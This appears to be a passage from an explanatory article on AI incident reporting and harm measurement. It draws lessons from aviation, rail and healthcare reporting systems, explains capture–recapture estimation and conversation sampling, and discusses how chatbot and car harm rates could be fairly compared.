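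An incident form also can't measure how often a system worked safely. At most, it can record how widely the system is deployed.

### Lessons from nine other industries

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a reporting scheme is usually meant either to help an industry learn from mistakes or to hold companies responsible for them. People are less likely to report a mistake voluntarily if they expect a fine. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems.

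An engineer can learn a lot from one well-described failure, and a regulator can fine a company over a single case. Neither use requires knowing how common a harm is, which helps explain why even mature reporting systems may be poor at measuring rates.

The best-known incident-reporting system designed for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. It removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use them to punish people. Pilots and others have filed more than two million reports since 1975. That total mostly reflects trust in the system rather than the danger of flying, and a less trusted system in a more dangerous industry could easily have a lower count.

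Railways tried to copy aviation's voluntary reporting program, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought it wasn't effective. AI is probably closer to rail than to aviation. AI companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. They also have almost no labor unions, which in aviation help run some of the other voluntary programs. Harm from AI is spread over many industries, whereas an airline incident stays within one.

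A law can make companies report incidents they would rather not disclose, but only if it is precise. When NHTSA's rules were unclear about which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles over the problems NHTSA had identified. Wei and Heim call the EU AI Act's definition of an incident "somewhat ambiguous", so companies may well respond to that law in the same way.

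Protection from lawsuits seems to encourage incident reporting. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports. That supports the approach of H.R. 9477, though the survey only measured what doctors said they would do.

Counting near misses would greatly change the totals. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm, according to another estimate. Reports of near misses are very useful for preventing accidents, but if robotaxi companies had to file them and chatbot companies didn't, a combined total would be meaningless.

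No single group sees every incident, so good coverage also depends on collecting reports from many kinds of people. In the longer version of their study, Wei and Heim describe reports of birds and other animals hitting commercial aircraft. Most came from one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and together they recorded an estimated 91% of collisions. For chatbots, the equivalent might combine reports from users, doctors, schools, courts and the companies that make them. According to Wei and Heim, not every AI developer has a form for users to report harm.

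Bird strikes leave a dead bird or a dent in the aircraft, so a 91% reporting rate is much easier to reach for them than for bad medical advice. Wei and Heim also took most of their examples from the United States and didn't weigh the costs of reporting against the benefits.

### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Mylius and other researchers want to track AI incidents the way health agencies track disease. These agencies agree on what counts as a case, watch how reports change over time, and use other data to estimate how many cases they missed, since not every sick person sees a doctor. Mengesha and colleagues took the first of these steps by defining exactly which conversations about self-harm they were looking for. Abraham and colleagues tested whether news-based counts of self-driving incidents followed official ones.

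One standard way to estimate missing cases, called capture–recapture, needs two separate lists. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of cases on each list and $m$ is the number on both. Suppose journalists find 60 serious injuries from chatbot advice in a year, hospitals find 50, and 6 appear on both lists. The journalists found 6 of the hospitals' 50 cases, or 12%. If they found the same share of all cases, there were about 500.

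The method fails if being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other. Suppose doctors become more likely to ask about chatbots after a patient's case has been in the news, and the overlap rises to 20. The estimate falls to 150, although only the way the hospitals found their cases has changed. AI incident databases have a serious version of this problem because they rely on much the same news stories, so an estimate from two of them would probably be far too low.

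A company, or an auditor with access to its records, could also check a million randomly chosen conversations for a defined harm, such as encouragement of suicide, instead of waiting for reports. If the sample contained 10 real cases, and a detector caught them all but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other conversations, people would have to read about 1,010 conversations, which is manageable. Ten cases would imply a rate of 1 in 100,000, with a plausible range from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 54,000.

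This would be far better evidence than a count of lawsuits, but it has serious drawbacks. Strangers would read people's most private conversations, and removing names doesn't always hide who someone is. The sample also wouldn't show what happened after a conversation ended, such as whether the user ignored dangerous advice or ended up in the hospital after following advice that looked harmless. Deepfakes would need a different method, since no company has a list of all the fake videos to sample from.

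### What would a fair comparison need?

None of the laws and plans in the first table clearly requires companies to publish how much people use their systems. H.R. 9477 would let the Commerce Secretary ask for additional information in each report, which could include usage, but the answer would stay secret. NHTSA doesn't require mileage either, but Waymo and California publish some mileage figures for cars.

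Chatbot companies could report how many conversations they handle, but a single total would invite misleading comparisons. Suppose two chatbots each encourage self-harm in 20 conversations a year:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Conversations with users in distress | 1 million | 1 million |
| Harmful conversations | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful per million conversations | 0.02 | 0.2 |
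| Harmful per million with users in distress | 20 | 20 |

Chatbot A is ten times safer by the first rate, but by the second rate the two are equally dangerous to the people most at risk. Chatbot A only looks safer because its users also ask for a lot of recipes. So a law would need to require companies to report totals by type of conversation, using the same definitions. Otherwise a company could lower its published rate by counting more mild sadness as distress.

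Companies would object that these totals reveal commercial secrets. That objection is fairly weak for broad annual totals, because OpenAI has already published its number of weekly users and the shares who show signs of suicidal planning or psychosis. Sorting conversations by subject also raises privacy concerns.

Even with good totals, a chatbot's rate per conversation can't be compared directly with a car's rate per mile because the units differ. One could compare the harm from an hour's use of each, or the harm each does to a typical user in a year, but the two comparisons might give different answers. Either comparison would also need to use the same injury threshold for both, and the same standard of proof that the machine caused the injury.
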